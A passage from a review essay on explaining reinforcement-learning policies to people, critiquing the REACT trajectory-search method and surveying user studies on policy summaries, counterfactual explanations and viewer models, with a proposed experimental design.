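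The arms' different speeds could also explain the returns, which would be less worrying than overfitting. In their summary, the researchers describe the least trained arm as fast but imprecise, and the others as slower but more precise. A slower arm loses more points when it starts far from the target, which would lower the median and spread out the returns even if the policy had learned a general way of moving. To distinguish this from overfitting, one could train a policy for equally long with varied gripper positions and see whether its returns spread out as much. The test would also need several policies from each stage, since a single training run may be unusual.

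The 2025 study covers much earlier stages of training, after 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000 steps. REACT had the highest return-spread fidelity for the 50,000-step policy, but it fell behind at 100,000 steps and gave no improvement over random starts at 150,000. Altmann and colleagues conclude that their method is most informative for early-stage policies and that maximising the score directly works better for mature ones.

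This is a serious limitation, because people usually want to inspect a policy just before they use it, after training has finished. A partial defence is that a good policy may behave similarly from almost every start, in which case no method could find widely different returns. A low score would then be accurate, but a search that missed something could produce the same score. If direct maximisation found more spread in the same policy, the search did miss some.

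### Which parts of the fitness formula help

REACT's fitness formula combines global diversity with differences in local diversity and certainty. Altmann and colleagues tested whether each part was useful by running the search with only some of the parts. Global diversity alone gave the highest return-spread fidelity.

If this result holds up, the method could be much simpler. Global diversity depends only on the positions the agent visits, so the search would no longer need the policy's action probabilities and could work on any controller that can be run. Researchers would also no longer have to decide how certainty should affect the score.

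The 2024 study had appeared to support the full formula. Altmann and colleagues found that all the components rose over the 40 generations. They also found that runs with low global diversity tended to differ more from the others in local diversity and certainty, which they saw as a reason to include both. But a search will usually raise whatever quantities its fitness formula contains, so the rise shows that the search works, not that every quantity is worth raising. The comparison with parts removed is a better test of whether each part belongs in the formula.

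The test still uses only one measure, which is based only on returns and lengths. Suppose an agent hesitates at a junction but always reaches the target by a short route. A viewer might want to know about the hesitation, and using certainty could bring it into the set, but the returns would hardly change. The result is a good reason to doubt that certainty helps REACT find varied returns, but it doesn't show whether certainty makes a set more useful to a viewer.

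### A weak rival and a missing comparison

The search that directly maximises return-spread fidelity does surprisingly badly. It optimises the same score that the researchers use to judge it, and it starts from random sets, so it should score at least as well as those sets. Instead it scores 0.25 on FlatGrid, against 0.35 for random sets, and less than a fifth of the random score on HoleyGrid.

One possible explanation is that the algorithm ranks runs one at a time, whereas the score measures the whole set. A failed run stands out in a set of successes, so it gets a high fitness and is kept. The next failed run may also get a high fitness. If the runs keep their old scores, the final set could consist almost entirely of failures with similar returns, and so have little spread. This would lower the score only if the code uses an ordinary average. A stronger method to compare against would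 try replacing an existing run with each new one, and keep the change only if the score of the whole set rose. Its score could never fall below that of the random starts it began with.

Random starts are also a weak baseline, because REACT chooses its ten runs from about 530. On the grids, the researchers could have run the policy from every possible starting cell, since there are at most 81. The appendices of the 2024 paper cover encoding lengths, population sizes, and crossover and mutation rates, but not this comparison.

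Those 81 runs would give the exact number of cells from which the agent fails. One could also swap runs in and out of a set of ten until no swap raised the score, then compare the result with REACT's 0.75. If the best set scored 0.8, REACT would have done nearly as well as possible, but if it scored 3, REACT's search would have missed most of the available spread.

Altmann and colleagues respond to the suggestion that simple sampling might be enough by arguing that it should work poorly on larger problems. This is a fair defence of testing a method on a small problem first. But the robot arm is already a much larger problem, and REACT's advantage there disappeared as the policy improved. So REACT shows an advantage on the grids, where a search is unnecessary, but the evidence is mixed on the robot arm, which needs one.

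Their other reply is that, on HoleyGrid, REACT's runs passed through almost the whole grid, while random starts mostly produced direct routes to the target. This coverage probably helps viewers, since someone who has seen the agent act in most cells has less to guess. But it is not independent evidence that the search works, because the fitness formula rewards runs for covering many cells and for keeping away from other runs.

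Altmann and colleagues also infer from the fitness formula that the agent would behave comparably in the states that REACT's runs did not cover. This inference is too strong, because the program evaluates only the starting states that the search tries, and two runs can be close together even when one ends at the target and the other in a hole. On a grid this small, running the policy from the remaining cells would show whether the agent does behave comparably there.

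### What fidelity usually means

Most researchers use fidelity to mean how closely an explanation matches the thing it explains. For policies, a common measure is action agreement, the share of states in which the explanation predicts the policy's action. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, use this definition:

F = (1 / |S|) · Σ 1{π_interp(s) = π_orig(s)}

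The expression in braces is 1 if the readable policy π_interp and the original policy π_orig choose the same action in state s, and 0 otherwise. If they agree in 83 of 100 states, the fidelity is 83%.

Qian and Zhao made readable copies of agents that play Atari games. Their program describes each screen with 16 numbers and estimates how much each number contributes to the agent's choice. It then sorts the states into as many groups as there are actions and picks one state on the border between each pair of groups. For Pac-Man, which has nine actions, this gives 36 border states. The program records what the original agent does in each of these states, then fits a decision tree or a regression formula to the results.

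They cite REACT for the general idea of fidelity, but the two scores have little in common. Return-spread fidelity compares the outcomes of runs by a single policy, while action agreement compares the choices of two policies in the same states. A set of very similar runs would score low on return-spread fidelity even if it let a viewer predict the agent perfectly, and a set with very different returns could score high but leave the viewer confused.

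High action agreement doesn't guarantee that an explanation captures what matters either. In Pac-Man, one of the regression formulas agreed with the original agent in 82.9% of states but played badly. In Road Runner, a decision tree agreed in only 54.7% of states yet outscored the agent it copied. Agreement is averaged over states, so every choice counts equally. A copy can have high agreement because it matches the agent along empty corridors, even if it differs whenever a ghost is near. It can also have low agreement because it chooses different moves that work just as well or better.

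A copy that plays better than the agent is a poor explanation of it if the copy usually chooses different actions. For someone who wants to understand the agent, action agreement is therefore more relevant than how well the copy plays, but it would help to report agreement separately for states where the choice of action matters.

Agreement with the policy is also hard to apply as a measure to REACT. Every action in a trajectory set comes from the policy, so agreement within the set is 100% for any method, including the single trajectory from the training start. Outside the set, there are no predictions to compare with the policy's actions until someone generalises from the ten recordings.

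### Training a stand-in for the viewer

A computer can generalise from explanations to new examples. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, trained a neural network on explanations and tested its predictions on examples it had not seen. The better it predicts, the more information the explanations must have contained, at least for a learner of that kind.

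Their explanations concern a reward function that a program has inferred from expert behaviour, so the stand-in has to predict rewards rather than actions. Each explanation shows two short pieces of trajectory that start in the same state, and the average reward for each. For example, a car that drives straight ahead might get 4 points and one that swerves towards the next lane might get 2. A viewer could guess that the reward function penalises swerving.

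The experiment took place in a simulated burning building on a grid, where Wehner and colleagues placed seven people to rescue, a fire extinguisher and various obstacles. It had four stages:

1. Train an expert agent, record 1,000 of its trajectories, and infer a reward function from them.
2. Train a policy on the inferred reward function and record another 1,000 trajectories. From each of these, take a short piece and generate an alternative to it.
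3. Describe the pieces with 46 features, such as the time spent using an item or the average distance from an object. Train the stand-in on 800 explanations to predict the average reward of each piece and the difference between the two.
4. Test the stand-in on 600 new explanations, which come from all the methods under comparison, and calculate how strongly its predictions correlate with the true values.

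Wehner and colleagues compared three ways of generating the alternatives. The most thorough is a tree search, which explores many sequences of actions and keeps the most promising. A second method, which needs less computation, makes the agent deviate from its original path three times and then follow its policy again. The baseline picks a random state and takes random actions. The first two methods choose the alternative with the highest quality score, a weighted sum of six criteria. These include a large difference in reward between the two pieces, similarity between their actions, and diversity, which favours explanations unlike the earlier ones.

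The stand-in predicted best after training on explanations from the tree search. It did significantly worse with the method that needs less computation and much worse with random alternatives. REACT lacks this kind of result, which connects how trajectories are chosen with how well a learner predicts new ones.

The stand-in had learned something general about the reward function, but the best correlations were no higher than 0.60, so its predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variation in the true values. Wehner and colleagues suggest several reasons, including too few examples, information lost in the 46 features, and a noisy reward function that often gives different rewards in seemingly similar situations.

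To find out which criteria helped, they also drew 30 random sets of weights, generated 1,000 explanations with each, and checked whether a higher weight on a criterion went with better predictions. The difference in reward between the two pieces mattered most. Diversity and three other criteria had a moderate positive association with prediction. This only modestly supports the idea that variety helps a learner, because 30 sets of weights are not many and diversity here mainly meant differences in the length and starting time of the pieces. A preference for short pieces made little difference or lowered the stand-in's performance.

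This comparison shares a weakness with REACT's. The tree search took about 15 seconds per explanation and the random method 0.04 seconds, so the random method could have produced over 350 candidates in the same time. Wehner and colleagues did not test the tree search against the candidate with the highest quality score from a random set of that size. They also chose the weights that gave the most informative explanations, which could help the two selective methods but not the random baseline, which doesn't use the weights.

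A bigger concern is that the network standing in for a person may not learn as people do. It needed 800 explanations, far more than anyone would watch, and it could weigh dozens of features at once. Wehner and colleagues note that people can consider only a few, so a viewer might benefit from short pieces even though the network did not. They tested one reward function in one environment, and they say the results do not prove the explanations would inform a person.

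A similar test for REACT would take little compute on the grid. The researchers could train a stand-in on ten runs from REACT, ten random runs, or runs from the training start, then have it predict what the agent would do from every other cell and check its predictions against the policy. With so few examples, the stand-in would have to generalise by a simple rule, and *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* has already compared some such rules.

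The scoring would need some care, because a varied set could make the predictions worse overall. Suppose the agent fails from two of the 81 cells, and a varied set of ten runs includes both failures while an ordinary set shows ten successes. For each cell, the stand-in predicts the same outcome as the run that started nearest to it. If each run is nearest to about seven of the other 71 cells, the stand-in wrongly predicts failure in about 14 cells after the varied set, and gets about 67 of the 81 right, or 83%. After the ordinary set, it predicts success everywhere and gets 79 right, or 98%, but misses both failures.

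The ordinary set scores higher on overall accuracy, while the varied set scores higher on the share of faults found. False alarms in 14 cells might matter more than two missed faults if the agent carries parcels, but the missed faults would probably matter more if it carries patients. A stand-in that used the whole path of each run could do better on both measures, and so might a person who could see from the recording that the agent had stopped at one doorway.

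## Experiments that show people varied or ordinary trajectories

In a 2021 machine-learning workshop paper, Frost and colleagues compared varied and ordinary runs directly. They showed people videos of an agent and then asked what it would do when it started in another room. An older study by Amir and Amir had more participants and tested how to choose clips from recorded games, so it is useful for judging variety but not new situations.

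### Steering the agent somewhere new

Frost and colleagues generate each varied run as follows:

1. Run the trained policy in its training environment and pause it at a random moment.
2. Let a second policy, the exploratory policy, move the agent for a fixed number of steps towards states that ordinary runs seldom visit.
3. Hand control back to the original policy and let it finish the run.
4. Show the viewer a video of what the original policy did after it took over again.

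They use the term "counterfactual state" for the state where the original policy takes over, because the video shows what the policy would do if it were in that state. The agent gets there by legal moves instead of being placed directly in a random cell, which guarantees that the state is reachable.

Ideally, the exploratory policy should bring the agent to the same states it will start from in use. If it does, and the environment responds to actions as it did in training, the videos show the same mixture of behaviour that the agent will produce in use, because the same policy acts in both cases. Nobody knows those starting states in advance, so Frost and colleagues assume that every reachable state is equally likely. A developer who expects only small changes could keep the agent within a certain distance of familiar states.

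Frost and colleagues expect the method to help with some other changes. If someone removes a piece of wall, the agent may carry on as if the wall were still there, so the videos would still be a good guide to its behaviour. If actions have unusual effects in a few places, viewers can't foresee those effects but may still predict what the agent does afterwards. The method is unlikely to help if the agent starts somewhere it could never have reached in training, or if actions work differently everywhere. The experiment tested only the simplest case, a new but reachable starting room.

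### Ten videos and ten questions

The agent moved through a grid of four rooms connected by doors and had to reach a goal. Frost and colleagues wrote the exploratory policy by hand. It picked a reachable cell uniformly at random and walked towards it. They call this policy an oracle because it relies on complete knowledge of the grid. Using it allowed them to test whether varied states help viewers without also testing whether a program can learn to explore.

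The participants were crowd workers in the United States, whom the researchers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person watched ten videos and answered ten questions. There were three groups:

- The random group saw ten random runs from the usual starting room.
- The critical-states group saw ten runs from the same room, each containing a state where the policy strongly favoured one action.
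- The varied group saw ten runs that continued from wherever the exploratory policy had taken the agent.

Frost and colleagues picked the varied runs at random and did not remove near-copies. If the rooms are equally large and the exploratory policy always arrives, ten such runs have a 94% chance of including any particular room (1 − 0.75¹⁰). This set is closer to the random starts that REACT uses as a baseline than to the set REACT finds by searching. The study can show whether new starting states help people, but not whether searching for unusual behaviour helps them further.

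In the first task, viewers saw the agent in a room where it usually failed, then watched three videos of what might happen next and had to pick the one that showed the real policy. The researchers had designed the other two policies by hand, one to succeed every time and the other to fail in a visibly different way.

In the second task, viewers saw the agent in a starting position and predicted whether it would reach the goal. This task used two policies, one that could succeed only from the top-left room and another only from the bottom-right room. The questions covered all four rooms.

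| Videos | Picked the real behaviour | Viewers | Predicted success or failure correctly | Viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% | 10 | 63% | 19 |
| Critical states | 15% | 10 | 64% | 17 |
| Varied starts | 36% | 10 | 69% | 21 |
| Guessing | 33% | – | 50% | – |

On the first task, the varied group did significantly better than the other two. The differences on the second task were not significant.

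### Why ordinary runs did worse than guessing

A viewer who learned nothing from the videos and guessed among the three answers would pick the real behaviour a third of the time. The random group picked it 4% of the time, so these viewers must have had a definite but wrong expectation. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only ten viewers. If each had chosen one answer at random and given it every time, the probability of all ten choosing a wrong one would be (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%.

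The likely reason is that participants had watched the agent succeed ten times in its usual room and expected it to succeed elsewhere. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. The published results don't separate the two wrong answers, so we can't confirm that people mostly chose the video of the successful policy.

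This result suggests that ordinary runs can mislead people, but the size of the effect depends on the policy. The researchers chose a room where the agent usually failed, so anyone who expected success was wrong on nearly every question. If the agent had learned a general skill, the same expectation would have been right, and people who watched ten ordinary runs might have scored very well. A fair estimate of how often ordinary runs mislead people would need to include both policies that generalise and policies that don't.

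### Why 36% is a weak result

The significant difference on the first task is between the groups. Frost and colleagues describe 36% as only marginally above guessing. If ten people each guess ten times, their combined score will fall between about 24% and 43% in 95% of such experiments. The uncertainty is probably larger, because one person's ten answers are likely to be similar.

A stricter baseline than random guessing is the score of a viewer who has learned only that the agent usually fails in the test room. That viewer could rule out the successful policy and guess between the other two videos, scoring about 50%. The group shown varied runs scored lower, although most of them had probably seen the agent fail in that room. The varied runs seem to have weakened a false expectation without giving viewers a reliable picture of what the agent does.

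Scores on the second task look better, but answering "it will fail" every time might have beaten all three groups. Each policy could succeed from only one room in four, so if the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, that answer would have been right 75% of the time, while the varied group scored 69%.

The usual assumption, that a policy gets the same result everywhere, also lowered scores less on the second task. All the videos of ordinary runs came from the top-left room, where one policy succeeded and the other failed. A viewer who made this assumption would have scored about 25% for the first policy and 75% for the second, or 50% on average. This may be why the random group did so much better on this task than on the first, leaving less room for varied runs to help.

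The study was too small to rule out a useful improvement on the second task. The number of people needed in each of two groups is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / d²

where d is the difference in average scores and σ is the standard deviation of individual scores. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With ten yes-or-no questions and an average score of 65%, luck alone makes σ about 15 percentage points. To detect the six-point difference between the random and varied groups, Frost and colleagues would have needed about 100 people in each. They had about 20.

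### What the setting limits

The exploratory policy had a map of the grid. In a more complicated environment, a program would have to learn to explore, and it might keep missing the states where the policy fails. The method would therefore probably be worse at finding such states there than it was in the grid.

The choice of viewers may have had the opposite effect. Crowd workers usually know little about reinforcement learning and have little time to study an agent, and some participants assumed that the policy would always act the same way in the same state. Frost and colleagues suggest repeating the test with developers, who could spend time getting to know the task and the kinds of mistakes policies make. Developers might learn more from varied runs, but ordinary runs might also mislead them less, so the difference between viewers of varied and ordinary runs could grow or shrink.

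The low scores in the first task are more worrying because the wrong answers were easy to tell apart from the real behaviour, at least for someone who knew what the agent does. In practice, a developer may have to distinguish a good policy from one that behaves almost identically until it reaches a certain doorway.

### Choosing the better Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir asked people to judge which of two Pac-Man agents played better. They trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, after which the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants learned the rules, passed a quiz, and then watched video summaries of two agents side by side. Both summaries were made by the same method, and neither showed the score. Participants chose the agent they would want to play on their behalf and earned ten cents for each correct choice.

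The first experiment had 40 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS, which picks clips of moments where the choice of action matters most, with random clips and with clips from the start of the recording. The clips from the start resemble what a person would see by watching the agent until they ran out of time. The second experiment had 48 participants and replaced the clips from the start with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids similar clips. Every summary had five clips of the same length, so no method gained an advantage by showing more.

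Amir and Amir report the results as odds ratios. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and an odds ratio of 2 means that one method doubles them. For example, if people were right 60% of the time with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.4 would mean they were right about 78% of the time with the other method.

| Comparison | Participants | Odds ratio for a correct choice |
|---|---|---|
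| HIGHLIGHTS against first clips | 40 | 12.1 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, first experiment | 40 | 2.4 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, second experiment | 48 | 3.1 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 48 | 5.2 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, two weakest agents only | 48 | 4.2 |

The first clips were especially misleading when people chose between the weakest and strongest agents, which should have been the easiest choice. Amir and Amir think this was because the strongest agent took more risks early in the game. One participant predicted that its game would end first because of its risky turns. As in the four-room grid, people confidently drew the wrong conclusion from ordinary footage.

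The last row of the table is the most direct test of variety, because its two methods differ only in how they treat similar clips. Variety helped people distinguish the two weakest agents, whose abilities were closest, but made no significant difference for the other two pairs.

Even this result depends on a few particular clips. Participants often explained their choice by saying they had seen ghosts catch the weakest agent or the middle agent eat ghosts. But ghosts presumably catch the middle agent in some games too, and its summary might have shown that instead if it had been made from a different batch of recordings. To show that variety itself helps, researchers would need to make many summaries of each agent and check that the advantage remains.

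People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the second experiment, they were much more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

Participants also rated which summaries were more helpful on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 was the strongest preference for HIGHLIGHTS. The median rating was 6 against the first clips and 5 against random clips. These preferences were statistically significant only for the strongest agent, which had more skills to show, such as luring ghosts close before eating a power pellet. Preferences between HIGHLIGHTS and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV were not significant, so researchers relying on ratings alone might have concluded that variety was unimportant, even though it had clearly affected accuracy for one pair.

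The study gives good evidence that choosing clips carefully is better than showing the beginning of a recording, and some evidence that variety among the clips helps. It does not test generated clips, because every clip came from ordinary games and the correct answer was the agent with the higher average score in such games. That agent could still fail whenever it starts in an unfamiliar part of the maze. Participants did not have to predict what either agent would do in a new situation.

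HIGHLIGHTS-DIV has since become a standard baseline. *From Actions to Words* (2025) compares it with written summaries of three agents in a small grid world: a goal-directed agent, a short-sighted one, and one that acts at random. Participants read or watch a summary and pick the matching agent from three videos of about 20 seconds. This tests whether people can recognise an agent among very different ones, which is easier than predicting when a mostly competent agent will fail.

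### REACT's claim about human viewers

In 2024, after their experiment on the grid with holes, Altmann and colleagues argued that ten varied runs "would allow a human to properly assess" the policy. In 2025, Altmann and colleagues reported that their method "significantly improves interpretability", but they based this on computed scores. Neither paper reports a study with human viewers.

For the most thoroughly trained robot-arm policy in the 2025 study, REACT's runs had no more varied returns than runs from random starts, but they covered a noticeably larger part of the space around the arm. Altmann and colleagues argue that this wider coverage still gives a more comprehensive view of the policy, which their score doesn't fully capture. They may be right, since seeing an arm succeed from many distant positions could justifiably make someone more confident in it. But the score can't confirm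 this benefit, so a study with viewers is needed to test it.

The experiment by Frost and colleagues offers indirect support, because viewers did better on one task after seeing the agent start in new places. It does not show whether REACT's search would have helped them more than random starts did, or whether ten unusual runs would have made them underrate the agent.

### A test that would decide the matter

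A decisive experiment would give everyone the same viewing time, say five minutes, with the freedom to replay. Ten runs each are not enough to make the groups equal, because an agent that gets stuck may wander about until time runs out, while a successful run can be over in seconds. Four groups would separate the possible reasons for an improvement:

| Group | Material | What the comparison with the row above would show |
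|---|---|---|
| A | One run from the training start | – |
| B | Ten runs from the training start | Whether more ordinary runs help |
| C | Ten runs from random new starts | Whether new situations help |
| D | Ten runs from a search such as REACT | Whether the search is worth the trouble |

Each person should be in one group and judge each policy only once. Amir and Amir had everyone use all the methods, which reduces the effect of differences between people, but someone who has seen a fault in one set will remember it when watching the next. The researchers should also produce several sets for each group, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky clip.

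The experiment needs several policies from separate training runs. Some should work from almost any starting state, some should fail in rare situations, and some should work only near the state where they started in training. Without the first kind, viewers could do well just by assuming that every policy is unreliable. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should run each policy from thousands of random starting states to measure how often and where it fails.

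They should then set aside fresh test situations that appear in none of the videos and ask three kinds of question:

- Will the agent reach its target from this position? Viewers give a probability.
- Can the agent get stuck in this part of the room at all?
- Out of 100 random starts, how many will end in failure?

Asking viewers for a probability lets researchers check whether their confidence is justified. If a viewer gives success a probability p, the researchers can score the answer as (p − o)², where o is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, and lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 when the agent succeeds and 0.81 when it fails. Answering 50% always scores 0.25, so a group that averages above 0.25 would have scored better by answering 50% every time. For policies that sometimes fail, the researchers should report scores on successes and failures separately.

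The other two questions matter because the groups may have opposite strengths. If an agent rarely fails, viewers in group B may see no failures and estimate the failure rate almost correctly, but say that the agent can't get stuck. Viewers in group D may know exactly where it gets stuck but greatly overestimate how often. A single accuracy score would hide this trade-off. If the results show this trade-off, a fifth group could see the searched runs with the true frequency printed beside each one.

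If individual scores vary as much as in the earlier calculation, detecting a five-point difference between two groups would take about 140 people per group, or 560 for all four. Amir and Amir paid each participant at most $2.40, so paying 560 people at that rate would cost about $1,350. More participants can't make up for having too few policies, though, because the results of a large study of one agent would still cover only that agent.

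The first version of the experiment could use a simulator, where failures are easy to count. Qian and Unhelkar, computer scientists at Rice University, point out that research on policy summaries has mostly used simulated robots and overlooked physical ones, so a second version with a real robot arm would be valuable, even if it tested fewer policies.

Researchers should agree in advance on which results would count against the search. If group C predicts failures as well as group D does, developers can skip the search and show people runs from random new starts. If group D does better only for policies with rare faults, the search is worth running when a rare fault would be serious. If group B matches both across all the policies, the poor scores in the four-room grid are probably due more to that particular agent than to ordinary runs in general.

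## Experiments on how viewers, formats and tasks affect understanding

Suppose ten videos show an agent crossing boards of coloured tiles and always stopping on a blue one. One viewer concludes that the agent's goal is to reach blue tiles. Another remembers that it turned left whenever a yellow tile lay ahead. On a new board where these two rules lead to different moves, the first viewer may predict every move correctly and the second hardly any. How much people learn from a set of trajectories therefore depends on how they reason. It also depends on what accompanies the videos and what people have to do afterwards.

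### Inferring a goal or copying similar cases

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, built a different summary for each of these viewers. They treated the choice of examples as a teaching problem. Given a model M of how the viewer learns, a program looks for the k examples from which that learner can best reconstruct the policy:

maximise ρ(π̂(T, M), π) over all sets T of k examples

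Each example pairs a state with the action the policy takes there. Learner M would infer the policy π̂(T, M) from the set T, and ρ measures how similar that policy is to the real policy π.

One way to model viewers is to assume they infer the agent's rewards by inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent could cross one red tile but takes a detour over three grey ones. If it chose well, and we ignore discounting, the rewards must satisfy 3 · w_grey ≥ w_red, where w is the reward for stepping on a tile of that colour. The program picks short runs whose constraints together narrow the possible rewards as far as it can.

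The other model imitates the examples it was given from similar states. For this model, the program repeatedly adds the example that most reduces wrong predictions on the remaining states.

The researchers tested both kinds of summary on a grid of coloured tiles, a small Pac-Man board and a simulator of HIV treatment. In the treatment simulator, a state consists of six blood measurements, and the agent decides whether to give each of two drugs. A simulated learner nearly always did best with the summary built for it. The researchers then used the grid and the treatment simulator in a study with 147 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person saw one summary from one of the two tasks and predicted the agent's action in nine new states.

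| Task and summary | Simulated imitator | Simulated reward-inferrer | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment, built for an imitator | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV treatment, built for a reward-inferrer | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Coloured grid, built for an imitator | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Coloured grid, built for a reward-inferrer | 11% | 100% | 37% |

In the treatment task, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, people did significantly better with the summary for imitators. This fits how they said they made their predictions, since 78% described comparing the new blood tests with the examples and only one person described working out what the treatments were for. In the grid task, where guessing would be right 20% of the time, the choice of summary made no significant difference. In that task, 27% of people described inferring a goal and 15% described copying, while the other answers were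 too vague to classify.

The grid participants who described inferring a goal got 66% of the actions right, and those who described copying got 27%. This doesn't prove that looking for a goal makes people more accurate. Someone who has worked out that the agent prefers blue tiles can both predict its moves and explain the prediction clearly, while someone who can't work out what the agent prefers may just match colours.

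People also noticed different features from the ones the models used. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only the colours mattered. In the treatment task, some compared the overall shape of the bar charts instead of the individual measurements. A program that measures similarity differently from people may therefore choose examples that people see as unrelated.

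The result in the treatment task may have another cause. The summary for imitators showed 12 separate states, while the other summary showed four runs of three steps each. Successive blood tests probably resemble each other, so the four runs may have covered fewer distinct cases. The same trade-off applies to methods that show complete trajectories, such as REACT, because a complete run helps the viewer see where the agent is heading but takes up time that could go to brief examples from many more states.

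### Practising with tests and corrected mistakes

People can also practise predicting the agent and learn from their errors. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) borrowed a technique from mathematics lessons in which pupils find and correct the mistake in a worked answer. The study used two simulated robots on small grids. One delivered a package and could pass through mud or recharge stations on the way, and the other could save energy by picking up a skateboard. Coloured shapes replaced the mud and the other features, so that participants had to learn what each feature did from the robot's behaviour.

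The lessons went as follows:

1. Participants watched the robot take the best route in several layouts that illustrated one trade-off, such as whether to cross mud or go around it.
2. They then had a test on a new layout. The control group predicted the robot's route. A second group predicted it and explained their reasoning. The third saw a wrong route, explained the mistake, then gave the right route and the reason for it.
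3. Anyone who answered incorrectly saw the correct route beside their own.
4. After all the lessons, everyone predicted routes in further layouts, and did so again 24 to 36 hours later.

Narayan took the wrong routes from the most common incorrect answers in an earlier study with the same tests, so each example addressed a mistake that people make. One such mistake was assuming that crossing mud carries a smaller penalty than two ordinary moves.

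The study began with 39 people, and 30 returned for the later test. The three groups did not differ significantly in the number of correct routes on either test (p = 0.53 and 0.87), or in regret, which is the reward of the best route minus that of the route the participant chose. Narayan writes in the abstract that the findings suggest better retention. This claim is based on average scores, which rose slightly between the two tests in the groups that gave explanations and fell in the control group. But this difference was not significant either (p = 0.59), and only eight of the 13 people in the self-explanation group came back.

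The experiment was too small to show that correcting errors is useless. Narayan estimates that a similar study would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40. The experiment also can't show whether demonstrations followed by tests are better than demonstrations alone, because all three groups took tests and got feedback.

Of the 25 people in the two groups that gave written explanations, 15 reasoned mostly about costs and rewards, and only two mostly copied earlier demonstrations. The reward-based group also predicted routes better than most of the others. In the treatment task, by contrast, nearly everyone copied. People may find it easier to think about goals when a robot is crossing a map than when a program is adjusting unfamiliar drugs. The lessons may also have encouraged people to think about goals, since each demonstration illustrated a trade-off between costs.

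### Putting two policies in the same situation

Many decisions require comparing policies, such as when a developer chooses which of two to release. Separate summaries make this difficult because they may show the agents in different situations. If one car brakes hard in its video and the other doesn't, the viewer can't tell whether the second car is more reckless or had no reason to brake.

In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir compare two agents by running them together. The first agent controls the game while the program checks which action the second would choose in each state. When their choices differ, the program lets the second agent play for a few steps, records the result, then returns to the state where they differed and continues with the first agent. It then repeats the process with the roles reversed. The viewer sees both continuations on the same screen.

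Agents can disagree hundreds of times, so the program keeps the five disagreements with the greatest importance:

Importance = |V(s₁) − V(s₂)|

Here s₁ and s₂ are the last states of the two continuations. V(s) is the sum of both agents' estimates of how good a state is, after the program rescales each agent's estimates to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the first agent's estimates for the two last states are 0.9 and 0.2, and the second agent's are 0.8 and 0.3. The totals are 1.7 and 0.5, so the importance is 1.2. If the second agent's estimates are instead 0.2 and 0.9, both totals are 1.1 and the importance is zero, even though the agents rank the two states in opposite order.

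The formula therefore favours disagreements where both agents end up rating the same continuation as better. This is useful for finding the stronger player, but it could easily leave out differences in taste, such as one driver preferring speed and another a large gap to the car ahead.

Two experiments are consistent with this. In the first, 74 people judged which of two agents played Frogger better, using either disagreement clips or a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent. Each pair came from a set of three agents, which averaged about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. People who saw disagreements were significantly more accurate for all three pairs. People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS summaries often thought the strongest agent was indecisive, probably because one clip showed its frog jumping back and forth between logs.

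In the second experiment, 45 people compared cars that had learned different driving preferences and said which car showed more of a given trait. Disagreements summaries led to significantly better answers than HIGHLIGHTS summaries for only one of the two pairs of cars. Much of that advantage came from an unlucky HIGHLIGHTS summary. A car that was supposed to keep its distance from others happened to be in the bottom lane in every clip, so it seemed to prefer that lane.

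### Choosing the situation that shows the difference

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing a search for revealing starting situations. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid that also contained lava, then marked the moves they would have made differently. The software compared several policies that the researchers had already trained and picked the one that agreed best with these corrections. Participants knew that the new policy could be better or worse than the old one, and over five rounds they decided whether to accept each update.

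One group got no demonstration, and the software applied every update automatically. The other three saw the old and new policies side by side, but on different boards:

- the board on which they had just corrected the agent;
- a random board from a collection of 18;
- the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

The last board helped people tell whether an update was an improvement, and Solomon and colleagues report that the benefit was statistically significant. It was particularly useful when the new policy was worse, because people otherwise tended to assume their corrections had helped.

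This is good evidence that the choice of situation matters to viewers, but the program chose the board by comparing scores, and participants had to judge which policy scored better. REACT ignores reward and looks for differences in movement and certainty, which may not answer the viewer's question as directly.

The board where two policies differ most can mislead viewers about which policy is better. For example, if an update gains one point on each of 17 boards and loses ten points on an eighteenth, the new policy is better by an average of 7/18, or about 0.4 points, but it does much worse on the board with the largest difference. Also showing viewers a random board or the average score would make this mistake less likely.

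### Adding the rewards that the agent expects

A video of a car changing lanes doesn't tell us whether it wanted to go faster or simply earned points for changing lanes. Septon and colleagues showed people more of the agent's own calculation through reward decomposition. The designer first divides the reward into parts, such as points for speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right. During training, the network learns a separate action value for each part, and the agent chooses the action with the highest total:

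Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Here c stands for one part of the reward. If moving left has values of 6 for changing lanes, 2 for speed and 1 for keeping right, its total is 9. A bar chart of these values shows that most of the agent's expected reward comes from changing lanes.

The bars represent expected totals, so they don't directly show how many points the agent gets each time. In Pac-Man, an ordinary pill is worth much less than a ghost, but a maze contains so many pills that an agent may expect most of its reward from them.

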